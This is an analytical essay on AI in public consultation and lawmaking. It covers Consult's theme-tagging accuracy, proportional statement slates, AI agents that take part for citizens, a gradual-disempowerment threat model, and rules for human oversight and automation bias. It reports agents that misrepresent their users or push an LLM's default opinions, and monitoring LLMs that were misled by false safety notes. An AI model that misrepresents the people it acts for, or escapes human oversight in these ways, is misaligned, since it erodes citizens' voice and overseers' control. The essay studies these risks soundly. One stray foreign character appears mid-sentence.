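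Consultations mostly collect written answers instead of votes. Software can convert each answer into an embedding, group the embeddings that lie close together, and have an LLM name each group, or an LLM can read the answers in batches and propose themes. With either method, somebody has to decide how specific the themes should be. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, and a tool that puts those 200 under "community impact" or drops them. ECNL, a European civil-society organisation, uses the term clustering bias for software merging different views into a dominant theme, and "statistical drowning" for software putting frequency above importance. Both could happen to the cleaners' views even if every sentence in the summary were true.

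A person summarising 10,000 letters also misses things. Lazar and Manuali think civil servants' analysis is plausibly both incomplete and biased, because people can't reliably process that much text. The useful comparison is therefore between imperfect AI summaries and imperfect human ones, and Britain has published some figures for it.

### Consult and the 22 hours

Consult first uses topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by subject, to propose themes for each question. Officials then add, edit or remove themes. Finally, LLMs assign one or more themes to every answer, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up and lets them read the answers assigned to it.

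Its best-known use was in the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, it processed over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, plus 22 hours of checks by experts. Horton (2025), drawing on the government's account, reported that doing the work by hand would have taken weeks.

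The experts checked a sample of the water review's 50,114 responses. In a later evaluation, reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check the themes on one answer. At that pace, they could check about 4,200 answers in 22 hours, if that figure counts one person's time. Checking one answer from every respondent would take about 265 hours, roughly a week's work for seven people. The review had 73 questions, so checking every answer would take longer. The UK government has said that officials will stop manually reviewing every response to major consultations, though they will always review the themes and how Consult sorts responses into them.

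The average also doesn't show whose responses a person read. The Independent Water Commission (2025) had its policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups one by one. Four organised campaigns accounted for 48,345 of the responses, or 96%, and the Commission merged many of these into the thematic analysis. There is a good case for this, since a long submission may contain evidence that doesn't fit any theme, and many campaign responses make much the same points. But it meant that respondents with staff who could write a long submission had the best chance of a careful human reading.

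Theme-finding helped bring out one view that the questionnaire didn't list. People could choose their top priority for the water system from a list, or select "other" and explain. Of the 361 explanations, 19% mentioned nationalisation, more than any other theme. Without free text, the questionnaire would have shown only that some people wanted something else.

### What the accuracy scores leave out

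The government says that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult had two chances to match somebody, and each group had one. If a third group of people had agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, independently, it would have matched at least one of them about 80% of the time. (Real agreements overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

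A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

If a reviewer tags an answer "noise" and "jobs" and the tool tags it only "noise", recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Evaluators average F1 over all the answers. For the Scottish Government's consultation on cosmetic procedures, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) report that Consult scored 0.76 and ranked the themes in nearly the same order as experts did. In the water review, the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other.

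The fullest account is *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the Consult tool. It covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 reviewers made 87,738 checks. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of answers, and Consult's average F1 score was 0.816. When two reviewers checked the same answer, their F1 score against each other was 0.710. The Incubator takes this as evidence that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

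That may be right, but the comparison favours Consult, because reviewers saw its themes before correcting them. When two people separately edit the same draft, each version will usually be closer to the draft than to the other person's version, even if the draft was bad. Anchoring would widen the gap. In a cleaner test, some reviewers would choose themes without seeing Consult's choices.

One result in the annex suggests that Consult's scores depend heavily on how the answers are checked. For answers from a separate campaign, Consult scored only about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The evaluation calls the findings encouraging but doesn't explain the increase.

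None of these averages would reveal that the cleaners' concern about job losses had been overlooked. If Consult missed it in all 100 of their answers and tagged the other 4,900 perfectly, its average score would still be at least 0.98. The Incubator's second test, which compares the ranking of themes before and after human correction, wouldn't reveal it either. Themes moved by half a place on average, but the test excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question, which here means fewer than 250 of the 5,000. The exclusion makes statistical sense, because the rankings of rare themes are unstable, and officials mostly want to know what came up most.

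Two other figures are more relevant to small groups. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers (about 3,200) "None of the above", meaning that the answer made a real point that no theme covered. The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list missed no common theme, but it could still have missed rare ones. Reviewers also added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their standards Consult left out themes more often than it included wrong ones.

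The evaluation checked whether Consult treats disabled people differently and found little sign that it does. Reviewers used "None of the above" for 4.41% of answers from people who reported a disability or health condition, 4.39% from people who didn't, and a slightly higher 5.80% from people who preferred not to say. They corrected Consult's themes about equally often for the first two groups. The evaluation didn't compare results by dialect or first language, where Tessler and colleagues expect LLMs' predictions to be weaker. ECNL wants a minimum accuracy for each group of speakers before officials rely on software to classify the tone of submissions, because such software may mistake passion for aggression.

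Weinberg says that current tools smooth over disagreement and favour the framing of majority-language speakers, but his examples are hypothetical. A town could test this fairly cheaply by adding 100 answers about cleaners' jobs to a real set, some in standard English, some in dialect and some in translation, and checking which versions reach the summary. Human analysts should take the same test, because Weinberg would bar any tool that preserves rare and dissenting views less well than people do.

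### A slate for 100 people

Ordering themes by frequency favours large groups. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a slate, a small set of statements that represents different views in proportion to how many people hold them.

The method asks an LLM two kinds of question. One is predictive: how well would this statement represent this person? The other asks for new wording: which statement would a group of a given size, drawn from these people, rate as highly as possible? With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement should stand for 20 people. The procedure then runs as follows:

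1. Ask for the statement that makes the rating of its 20th most satisfied person as high as possible.
2. Assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, until everybody has a statement.

With n people and k statements, the procedure guarantees some representation to any group of at least n/k people who agree closely enough. Suppose a group of that size, 20 cleaners, would all rate "protect cleaning jobs" at least 8 out of 10. The procedure must then give at least one of them a statement that she rates at least 8.

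At the start of the round in which the first cleaner receives a statement, all 20 cleaners are still available, so "protect cleaning jobs" could give 20 people an 8. The procedure picks the statement that gives its 20th person the highest score, so all 20 people who receive the chosen statement, including that first cleaner, get at least an 8.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It protects the group from being ignored, but 19 of the cleaners could still receive statements they like less. A group of only twelve cleaners would have no guarantee. To protect groups of five, the slate would need 20 statements, and it would start to resemble the pile of letters it was meant to replace. With a single statement, n/k equals the total number of participants, so a group statement like those the Habermas Machine writes can't offer a minority this protection.

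The guarantee also assumes that the LLM predicts everyone's ratings correctly and finds the best available statement. People's answers have to reveal what they think, and an 8 has to mean roughly the same from one person as from another. Lazar and Manuali describe a pilot on abortion policy in which 84% of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", an impressive result for a subject on which people differ so sharply. But if 16 people in 100 are dissatisfied, it matters whether they share an objection. Scattered individuals would suggest ordinary prediction errors, whereas 16 people with the same objection would be a minority that the slate has missed, and the guarantee would still hold because they number fewer than 20.

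A council can't enact all five statements, so somebody will still lose the vote. Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs well away from formal decisions and use them to strengthen the wider public debate. A slate of statements could help with that if councillors and newspapers read it before the vote, because councillors would then know whose views they were voting against.

### Objecting to the summary

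In one sense, a cleaner whose letter went into Consult has taken part. If the summary is accurate and councillors act on it, her view may change the ordinance without her seeing how. Someone who values participation for its results could accept that, as long as somebody checks the summary's accuracy. On the view that participation is a right, she has a further complaint if the council attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold and gives her no way to say so.

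Letting her object also has a practical advantage, because she knows what she meant. ECNL recommends that participants be able to trace their own submission to its place in the AI's output, and that officials allow a second period of review. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how the state's Engaged California programme used AI to summarise public employees' ideas for making government more efficient, and let decision-makers link recommendations back to individual employees' comments. Employees would need the same links to find out what had become of their own comments.

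Human clerks have seldom offered respondents anything like this, but there is more reason to ask it of software. A clerk with 40 letters could discuss them with anyone who asked, whereas an official with 50,000 has read only a fraction of them. Software has also made individual replies cheap, so a council could email each respondent the themes it had recorded for her answer and ask whether they were right. If each spent 19 seconds on this, the council would get its 265 hours of checking without paying for them, though it would still have to deal with the corrections. A second round would also delay decisions, and a campaign that flooded the first round could flood the second.

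Suppose 60 of the 100 cleaners reply that "economic impact" is wrong and that they wrote about losing their jobs. An official would then know that a theme was missing, which neither the average score nor the ranking test could show. Cleaners who never answered the consultation would not get an email, so their views would still be unheard.

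## AI agents that take part in people's place

An AI representative is an AI agent that takes the place of a particular person or group in stating their views, arguing for them or voting according to them. It might, for example, speak for cleaners who never answered a consultation. In 2018 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed a version of this idea, which he called augmented democracy. Parties offer policies in bundles, and voters accept them partly because nobody has time to judge hundreds of policies one by one. Software given a citizen's preferences could assess each policy for her, and might support one party's housing plan and another's plan for schools.

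### What the agent knows about the person

An AI agent can represent a person only as faithfully as its information about them allows. The easiest information to collect is a list of traits such as age, education and political leaning. Survey answers and past choices are more specific, and an interview about the issue being considered is more specific still. An LLM uses this information to produce an opinion, a speech, a ranking or a ballot.

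Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the simplest kind of agent with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. He fine-tuned six LLMs on the traits and choices of half the participants, then had them predict the other half's choices. The best was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the LLMs also beat a rule that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side. But the LLMs had no data on the previous choices of the者 people whose choices they predicted, so they could only predict what, say, a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro would tend to choose.

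An ordinance contains many choices, and the chance that an agent gets at least one wrong grows with each. If it is right 77% of the time on each of five unrelated choices, it gets all five right for only 27% of people.

Some of these errors cancel out when votes are counted. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want a cap on holiday lets and 40 don't, and their agents are right 77% of the time on both sides. On average, 55 agents will vote for the cap, and it passes. Now suppose the agents predict every opponent correctly but still get 23% of the supporters wrong. Overall accuracy rises to 86%, but only 46 agents vote for the cap, and it fails. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors are split between the two sides. Accuracy did differ between groups in the Brazilian study, where all six LLMs predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree.

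The predictions were still useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Estimates of each policy's popularity from 5% of the participants, about 13 people, matched the full sample's results poorly, with an R² (a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.3. Adding an LLM's predictions for some of the other participants raised the R² to about 0.75. This improvement is more useful to a pollster than to a citizen who wants her own view to count.

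### Votes for people who stayed at home

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared LLMs' ballots with those real voters had cast in the 2023 participatory budgeting vote in Aarau, Switzerland. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects their city should fund, often from a long list. The researchers gave the LLMs those voters' survey answers about themselves, their politics and the kinds of project they favoured.

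The AI voters' ballots matched people's by an average of 5.68% on a measure that compares two ballots one pair of projects at a time. In US national elections, where the AI had only two options, the match was 84.5%. Leaving out what voters had said about kinds of project reduced accuracy the most, and leaving out their political interests reduced it the least. The AI voters also contradicted themselves when the ballot format changed, for instance from approving projects to distributing points. People's choices stayed about 97% consistent across formats, compared with about 74% for GPT-4o mini's.

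Even so, the winning projects often matched the real winners, particularly under proportional counting rules such as equal shares, which Aarau had used. Equal shares splits the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. If 100 voters have 10 each, a playground costing 200 needs 20 supporters. Under two proportional rules, the collective results matched the real ones by 69.9% on average.

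That is weaker evidence for the AI voters than it looks. Under equal shares, cheap projects need so few supporters that they tend to win whoever votes. With 80% of Aarau's voters missing and no AI replacing them, 84% of the winning projects still won. The outcome would therefore also change little if many of the AI voters' ballots were wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried AI stand-ins for people who are likely to abstain. They removed voters whose survey answers suggested low engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions, then replaced some of them with AI voters. The stand-ins restored part of the original result, including some projects that had lost only because their supporters were missing, and they helped more here than when they replaced voters chosen at random. But everyone in this test had voted and answered detailed surveys. Someone who ignores a consultation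 will probably ignore the survey too, so their agent would have to guess their preferences from their traits. The LLMs tested were small or old, and newer ones may guess better.

### An agent that joins in on its own

The agents in Brazil and Aarau chose between options that people had written. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which agents also write the options. A user's agent interviews her and keeps notes, which it uses in every discussion. At intervals she sets, it checks the open discussions and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. In each one, it writes an opinion for her, ranks the group statements and may add one of its own. The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. The user can edit or withdraw any of her agent's contributions, but she may not know the discussion exists.

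By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (0.745 on a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum) than those they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of LLMs, were just as alike as the site's own. The LLM probably filled the gaps in its notes with its own default opinion, as it does with a clerk's prompt, although users of such a site may also agree with each other a good deal.

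Users could have caught this by checking. A weekly email showed each of them the action that another LLM had rated most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users with an agent hosted on the site, only 8 ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been content, but there is no way to tell them apart from users who neglected to check. When a user does correct her agent, the correction usually updates its notes and so changes its future opinions. Its past contributions to similar discussions stay the same until she finds and edits each one. The more active the agent has been, the more work this takes.

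The winning statements were also hard to turn into policy. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using LLMs as judges. The site's method scored highest for representing the agents but only around 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could draft from the result. An LLM told to be specific wrote more usable statements, but fewer agents recognised them as their own. So if a council asked 5,000 agents about holiday lets, it might learn that they favour "a fair balance", and a clerk or another LLM would then choose how many nights to allow.

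### What people thought of their agents

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would want such an agent. They first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. The drafts contained some sensible ideas, such as human approval for high-stakes actions. But every discussion ended as soon as it was allowed to because the agents already agreed, and five real neighbours would rarely agree so quickly. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

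In almost 6,000 further simulated discussions, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. An agent had more influence if it was told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences in numbers, or if it spoke later. More analytical arguments made no significant difference. Of the five LLMs tested, Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If a council used such agents, a landlord who knew how to instruct one, or paid for a better LLM, could have more influence than a cleaner who felt just as strongly.

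In the United States, 746 people tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf, and in the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. People rated the first two about equally fair.

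Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. Some were glad of the help, and one had found it hard to keep up with the "AI bots" in the direct discussion. Others disliked watching. "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," one wrote, and another complained of having no agency. Participants whose agents argued more stubbornly for them were more enthusiastic about being represented, but if everyone sends a stubborn agent, the discussion may go badly for all of them.

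Judgements of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for taking part directly. A more faithful agent might therefore not remove that preference, because some people seem to want to do the arguing themselves, as someone who regards participation as a right would expect. The baseline was unusual, though, because people who took part directly were talking to machines. Participants were evenly split when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans.

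### Agents that represent nobody

Agents may also change a group simply by belonging to it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) reported an experiment in which agents represented no one and had no special role. Groups of 24 played a 40-round game. In each round, random pairs saw the same abstract shape, and each partner wrote a one-sentence description of it. Partners earned more if their descriptions were similar. Participants knew only that some partners might be AI.

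| Agents in the group | People in the group | Final agreement compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 16 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 12 | 15% lower |
| 18 | 6 | about 4% higher |

When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped them agree. With an intermediate number of agents, neither side adapted fully to the other. The group with 18 agents agreed well again, but it described the shape with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", while groups led by people used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". People in the 18-agent group said they agreed less with the final description than people in the three-agent group did.

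The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less. When Chen and colleagues instructed agents to stick to their own wording, the agents gained more influence over the ideas in the final description, though the group agreed less. An AI representative that sticks to its user's brief would behave rather like those agents. If many representatives also share an LLM's defaults, as they seemed to on Habermolt, they could pull a residents' meeting towards wording that didn't come from any resident.

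However, the experiment was small, with 127 human participants across all its conditions. Each condition apparently had only one group, and the last included just six people. People also have little stake in what a shape is called, and they might be harder to sway on a decision that would put them out of work.

### Better than silence?

The case for delegation rests on people's limited attention. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but every participant still has to write one, read the result and come back for the next round. An AI representative can do this for them. It can follow six consultations a year for a cleaner whose long shifts leave her no time to do so. It could also take part in technical discussions for which she has no training, or in ones that involve information a government can't publish. Without it she would often not take part at all, and a rough account of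 her views may be better than none. Her councillor has probably never asked her about an issue such as holiday lets, so her existing representatives aren't obviously more faithful to her views.

However, a prediction of her view is not her judgement. Her agent may correctly predict that she would oppose the cap, but she hasn't weighed or decided anything. She might also have changed her mind if she had been at the meeting. Suppose the owners' association tells the meeting that the cap would exempt most of the flats she cleans. She might then drop her objection, while an agent that works from last spring's interview would go on objecting. An agent that dropped the objection by itself would be no better, because she still wouldn't have made the decision.

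The evidence on frozen views is less worrying than this suggests. In the budget study, people's preferred budgets moved by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part directly and by 13.9 when an agent took part for them. So people do reconsider when they are represented, perhaps because the interview makes them think. But the agent argued from the interview, so any change of mind during the discussion came too late to affect the budget being discussed. A bigger change also isn't necessarily better, particularly after a conversation with four LLMs.

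Some people also stay silent on purpose. A resident who boycotts a consultation because she thinks it is a sham has expressed a view, and an agent that answers for her would undo her boycott. Majumdar and colleagues would exclude such people and give representatives only to those who want to vote but face some obstacle. Telling the two groups apart requires asking them, and getting answers from people who don't take part is the problem the agents were supposed to solve.

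Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent the people they act for could distort results while making participation look broad. A council might mistake the opinions of 5,000 agents for those of 5,000 people who had thought about the question. California's new limit on the volume of AI-assisted comments might already rule out an agent that comments on everything.

### A representative that its user can correct or dismiss

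If the cleaner chose her agent herself, and can read everything it submits, correct it and dismiss it at any moment, she has more control over it than over her councillor. On the four-part test, such an agent does best on responsiveness. In the simulated discussions, agents reliably moved the outcome towards the preferences they represented. Anyone can check this by rerunning the discussion with different instructions. The result is less reassuring if the change in outcome depends on how long-winded the agent is, or if the agent mostly repeats its LLM's opinion.

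An agent could also read four hundred counterproposals and point the person it represents to the three that protect cleaning jobs, or draft a new one. But it can't get any of them onto the ballot if the council votes under a closed rule.

Understanding can't be delegated in the same way. If the cleaner has never opened the ordinance, she hasn't understood it, however well her agent processed it. The agent would do much better if it called her before the vote to explain the cap and ask what she wanted, but that would use up some of the attention it was meant to save. Answerability is also hard to delegate, because she can hardly give reasons for an opinion she hasn't read, and the reasons the agent supplies may never have been hers.

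A person's power to correct and dismiss her AI agent helps only if she uses it, and few Habermolt users did. She also has to use it in time, because if she dismisses the agent the day after it has voted for a cap, the cap stays in force. An AI representative is therefore easier to defend in a consultation, where somebody can still correct the record, than in a binding vote.

### If institutions stop needing people

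All this assumes that a council will act on what people or their agents tell it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that over the long run AI could remove much of the council's reason to do so, even if no AI seeks power and AI improves only gradually.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections are only the most visible reason institutions serve people. States also need people to work, pay taxes, fight, staff the offices and mostly obey the law without being forced to, so a government that ruins its population loses the support it runs on. As evidence, they point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive because they depend less on taxpayers.

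Political scientists dispute that evidence. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to promote dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the damage appears from the 1970s onwards, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income. Pensioners also complicate the argument, since they do little paid work and governments still court them, apparently because they vote, although the states they vote in depend on everybody else's work.

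The next premise is that AI will reduce this dependence. If AI does most of the work, taxes on its profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated police forces, armies and offices would have no people in them who might object to an order or refuse it. Competition would push governments and companies to automate even if their leaders had doubts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this premise. They argue that organisations take decades to absorb a technology of this kind, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of human work. If they are right, institutions will keep needing people for a long time. But their argument depends on people remaining useful as supervisors, and the evidence on automation bias and loss of skill makes that less certain.

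These premises imply that people could keep participating formally while having less and less influence. They would still vote and politicians would still sign laws, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A government could also ignore voters with less serious consequences than it would face now. Parts of this are already visible in Kingsland, although the council there still gave weight to objections from outside city hall.

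Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to stop this loss of influence even if they notice it, because the systems they would use to resist are changing at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The paper also doubts that the state, the economy and culture will keep each other in check. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves an economic problem but makes people dependent on the state just when the state has stopped depending on them. This example shows only that such checks can fail. The final step of the argument, from lost influence to a permanent catastrophe and possibly extinction, is the most speculative, and someone who rejects it can still accept that votes would have less influence.

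Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, AI delegates that would argue faithfully for people's interests and keep up with automated institutions. They don't claim this would be enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear. Their premises explain why delegates could be only part of such a plan, because a delegate makes up for people's lack of time and expertise but doesn't make the state need them again. A council has to take into account that five thousand cleaners can stop work. The cleaners' delegates can only argue, so they depend on the council having some other reason to listen, such as an election it could lose.

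## Rules and procedures meant to keep the decision with people

The most common rule for AI in government is that a person must review what it produces. Kingsland's city manager, for example, said that every ordinance gets human review. The rule adds little work, because somebody was probably going to read the text anyway. But Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that it gives false comfort.

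Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Requirements to preserve discretion are stronger, but officials often use that discretion badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, and American judges often depart from risk scores to detain defendants whose scores favoured release.

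A rule that relies on people for checks they can't do makes a bad system look safe to adopt, and it shifts the blame for the system's errors onto those people. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest a man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The equivalent in Kingsland would be to blame the water superintendent, who read the ordinance, for the annual fee.

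However, most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about individuals, which an official can only accept or reject. A reviewer of a machine draft can rewrite a clause, compare it with the statute it amends or ask the committee what it wanted. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. Bresciani (2025) offers a defence that depends less on the reviewer, arguing that human experts' advice to parliaments can also be opaque and biased, and that AI's contributions are constitutionally neutral as long as they remain open to public debate. But people can only debate a choice they have noticed, and nobody in Kingsland seems to have noticed the new power for the city manager.

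Green would keep review but require an agency to show in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned review works when tested on people. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before a department uses it. He also thinks that the more discretion a decision requires, the smaller the algorithm's part should be. Writing an ordinance mostly requires discretion, except in passages that restate existing law. A city of 20,000 can hardly run experiments on its own reviewers, but a state or an association of towns could run one set for all its towns.

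### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known version of the review rule. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as consolidated on 27 July 2026). The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

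Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough and fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice. Automation bias also comes from heavy workloads and poor training, which the organisation using the system controls. A separate article requires that organisation to choose competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier read this as implying that the organisation must also counter the bias.

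Enforcement would be difficult. It is rarely possible to prove from one bad decision that bias caused it. A court would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and for a policy choice there may be no such answer. A provider anxious to avoid a fine could also overcorrect, designing its system so that people reject good output. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on what works.

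The Act's rules for high-risk AI probably don't apply to legislative drafting. In SpringLex's unofficial copy, the relevant entry in the annex of high-risk uses covers AI that helps judicial authorities interpret facts and law, and AI meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them. A council's vote on an ordinance is neither an election nor a referendum. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software for drafting judgments among its examples, but doesn't mention software for drafting laws. An AI that drafts an ordinance for every landlord in a town is therefore most likely not high-risk, even though one that drafts a judgment against a single landlord is. If the town put that ordinance to a referendum, a political group's chatbot for persuading voters to support it would be covered.

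The boundary could still move, because the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were only a draft on 3 September 2026, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). The duties don't apply yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for high-risk systems among the changes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives those dates as 2 December 2027, for the uses in the annex, and 2 August 2028.

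### Aims before drafts

A council can adopt stricter rules for itself. It could require each member to write down, before anybody opens an AI tool, what the ordinance should achieve and what it must not do. One member might write that holiday lets should stop emptying the old town in winter, and that the rules mustn't apply to people who have come to the town to work. Members can then compare the draft with their own notes. Anyone can also use the notes later to measure how far the draft changed members' views, which helps with the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

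The best-known experiment on deciding before seeing an AI's answer is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Its 199 participants did a nutrition task that involved replacing an ingredient in a meal. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with designs that showed the advice and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Green lists the approach among the promising ways to improve oversight.

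People who form a view before seeing the AI's advice may still abandon it, as some of the pathologists and analysts described earlier did. An aim may be easier to hold on to than an estimate, because a councillor can check a draft against "don't catch people who come here to work" without knowing the right number of nights. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested.

The procedure takes each member about half an hour and causes some irritation. Members may also become reluctant to change a view once they have stated it. It therefore seems wiser to have them record their aims and red lines than a preferred number of nights, so they can still change their minds about the means.

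### Several drafts instead of one

Asking for several drafts gives members a wider choice than a single draft does, but only if the drafts differ in policy. Using tools from three companies may not produce those differences. The clerk will probably get more variety by changing the brief. Members who disagree could each write a brief, or the clerk could present two AI drafts alongside an ordinance that another town wrote without AI.

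A method described in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) could supply further briefs. An LLM plays a set of stakeholders who criticise a draft, revises the draft to satisfy them better, and repeats the process. In a small trial, this produced a more detailed plan for reducing violent crime than a simple request did. John Hollywood, who describes the trial, considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion. The criticisms are still the LLM's guesses about what people such as landlords and cleaners would say. The method also works towards one compromise, so a council that wants real alternatives should ask for each stakeholder's preferred version before the LLM merges them.

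Three AI drafts of 60 clauses each make 180 clauses, which nobody will read carefully. A table of the points on which the drafts differ is much shorter, but it omits everything they have in common, which is where the AI's training text has probably had the most influence. If all three drafts exempt owner-occupiers, for example, the table won't show the exemption.

### A source and a name for every number

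The clerk can catch shared defaults by listing every number in the draft, and every clause that gives somebody a power, whether or not the drafts differ. Beside each entry, the clerk records where it came from and who chose it. Kingsland's list might have looked like this:

| Provision | Source | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Noise limit of 65 decibels by day | DeKalb County's draft | Nobody yet |
| City manager may approve other cooling systems | Not yet traced | Nobody yet |
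| $25 a year for each backflow device | ChatGPT | Nobody yet |
| Tiny homes 500 feet from subdivisions | ChatGPT or the city manager | Nobody yet |

The council may not vote until a person's name has replaced every "nobody yet." Copying DeKalb's noise limit is acceptable, provided somebody in Kingsland decides it suits Kingsland.

Two strands of research support this indirectly. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises research in which explanations of an AI's output reduced over-reliance when they made checking easy compared with doing the task alone. A reference to DeKalb's draft makes the noise limit easy to check, but it can't show whether 65 decibels is a good limit, so the list needs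 a name as well as a source.

Liu and Gao's own experiment suggests caution about letting one AI fill in the sources and another check them, as an office short of time will be tempted to do. They asked LLMs to look for security faults in computer code and attached notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. False notes saying that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did no significant harm, because the LLMs checked the code. "Taken from the state's model ordinance" is the kind of reassuring note the LLMs tended to accept. Checking each note in a separate request recovered 12 percentage points of accuracy for one LLM, but the gain for another was smaller and uncertain.

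Each entry in the list takes perhaps a quarter of an hour. The main danger, which Green describes, is that a junior person ends up taking the blame. If the clerk signs for everything, the names mean nothing. The person named should have the authority to choose differently, and is usually a council member. The official who runs the service should see the list before that person signs.

### Amendments, hearings and disclosure

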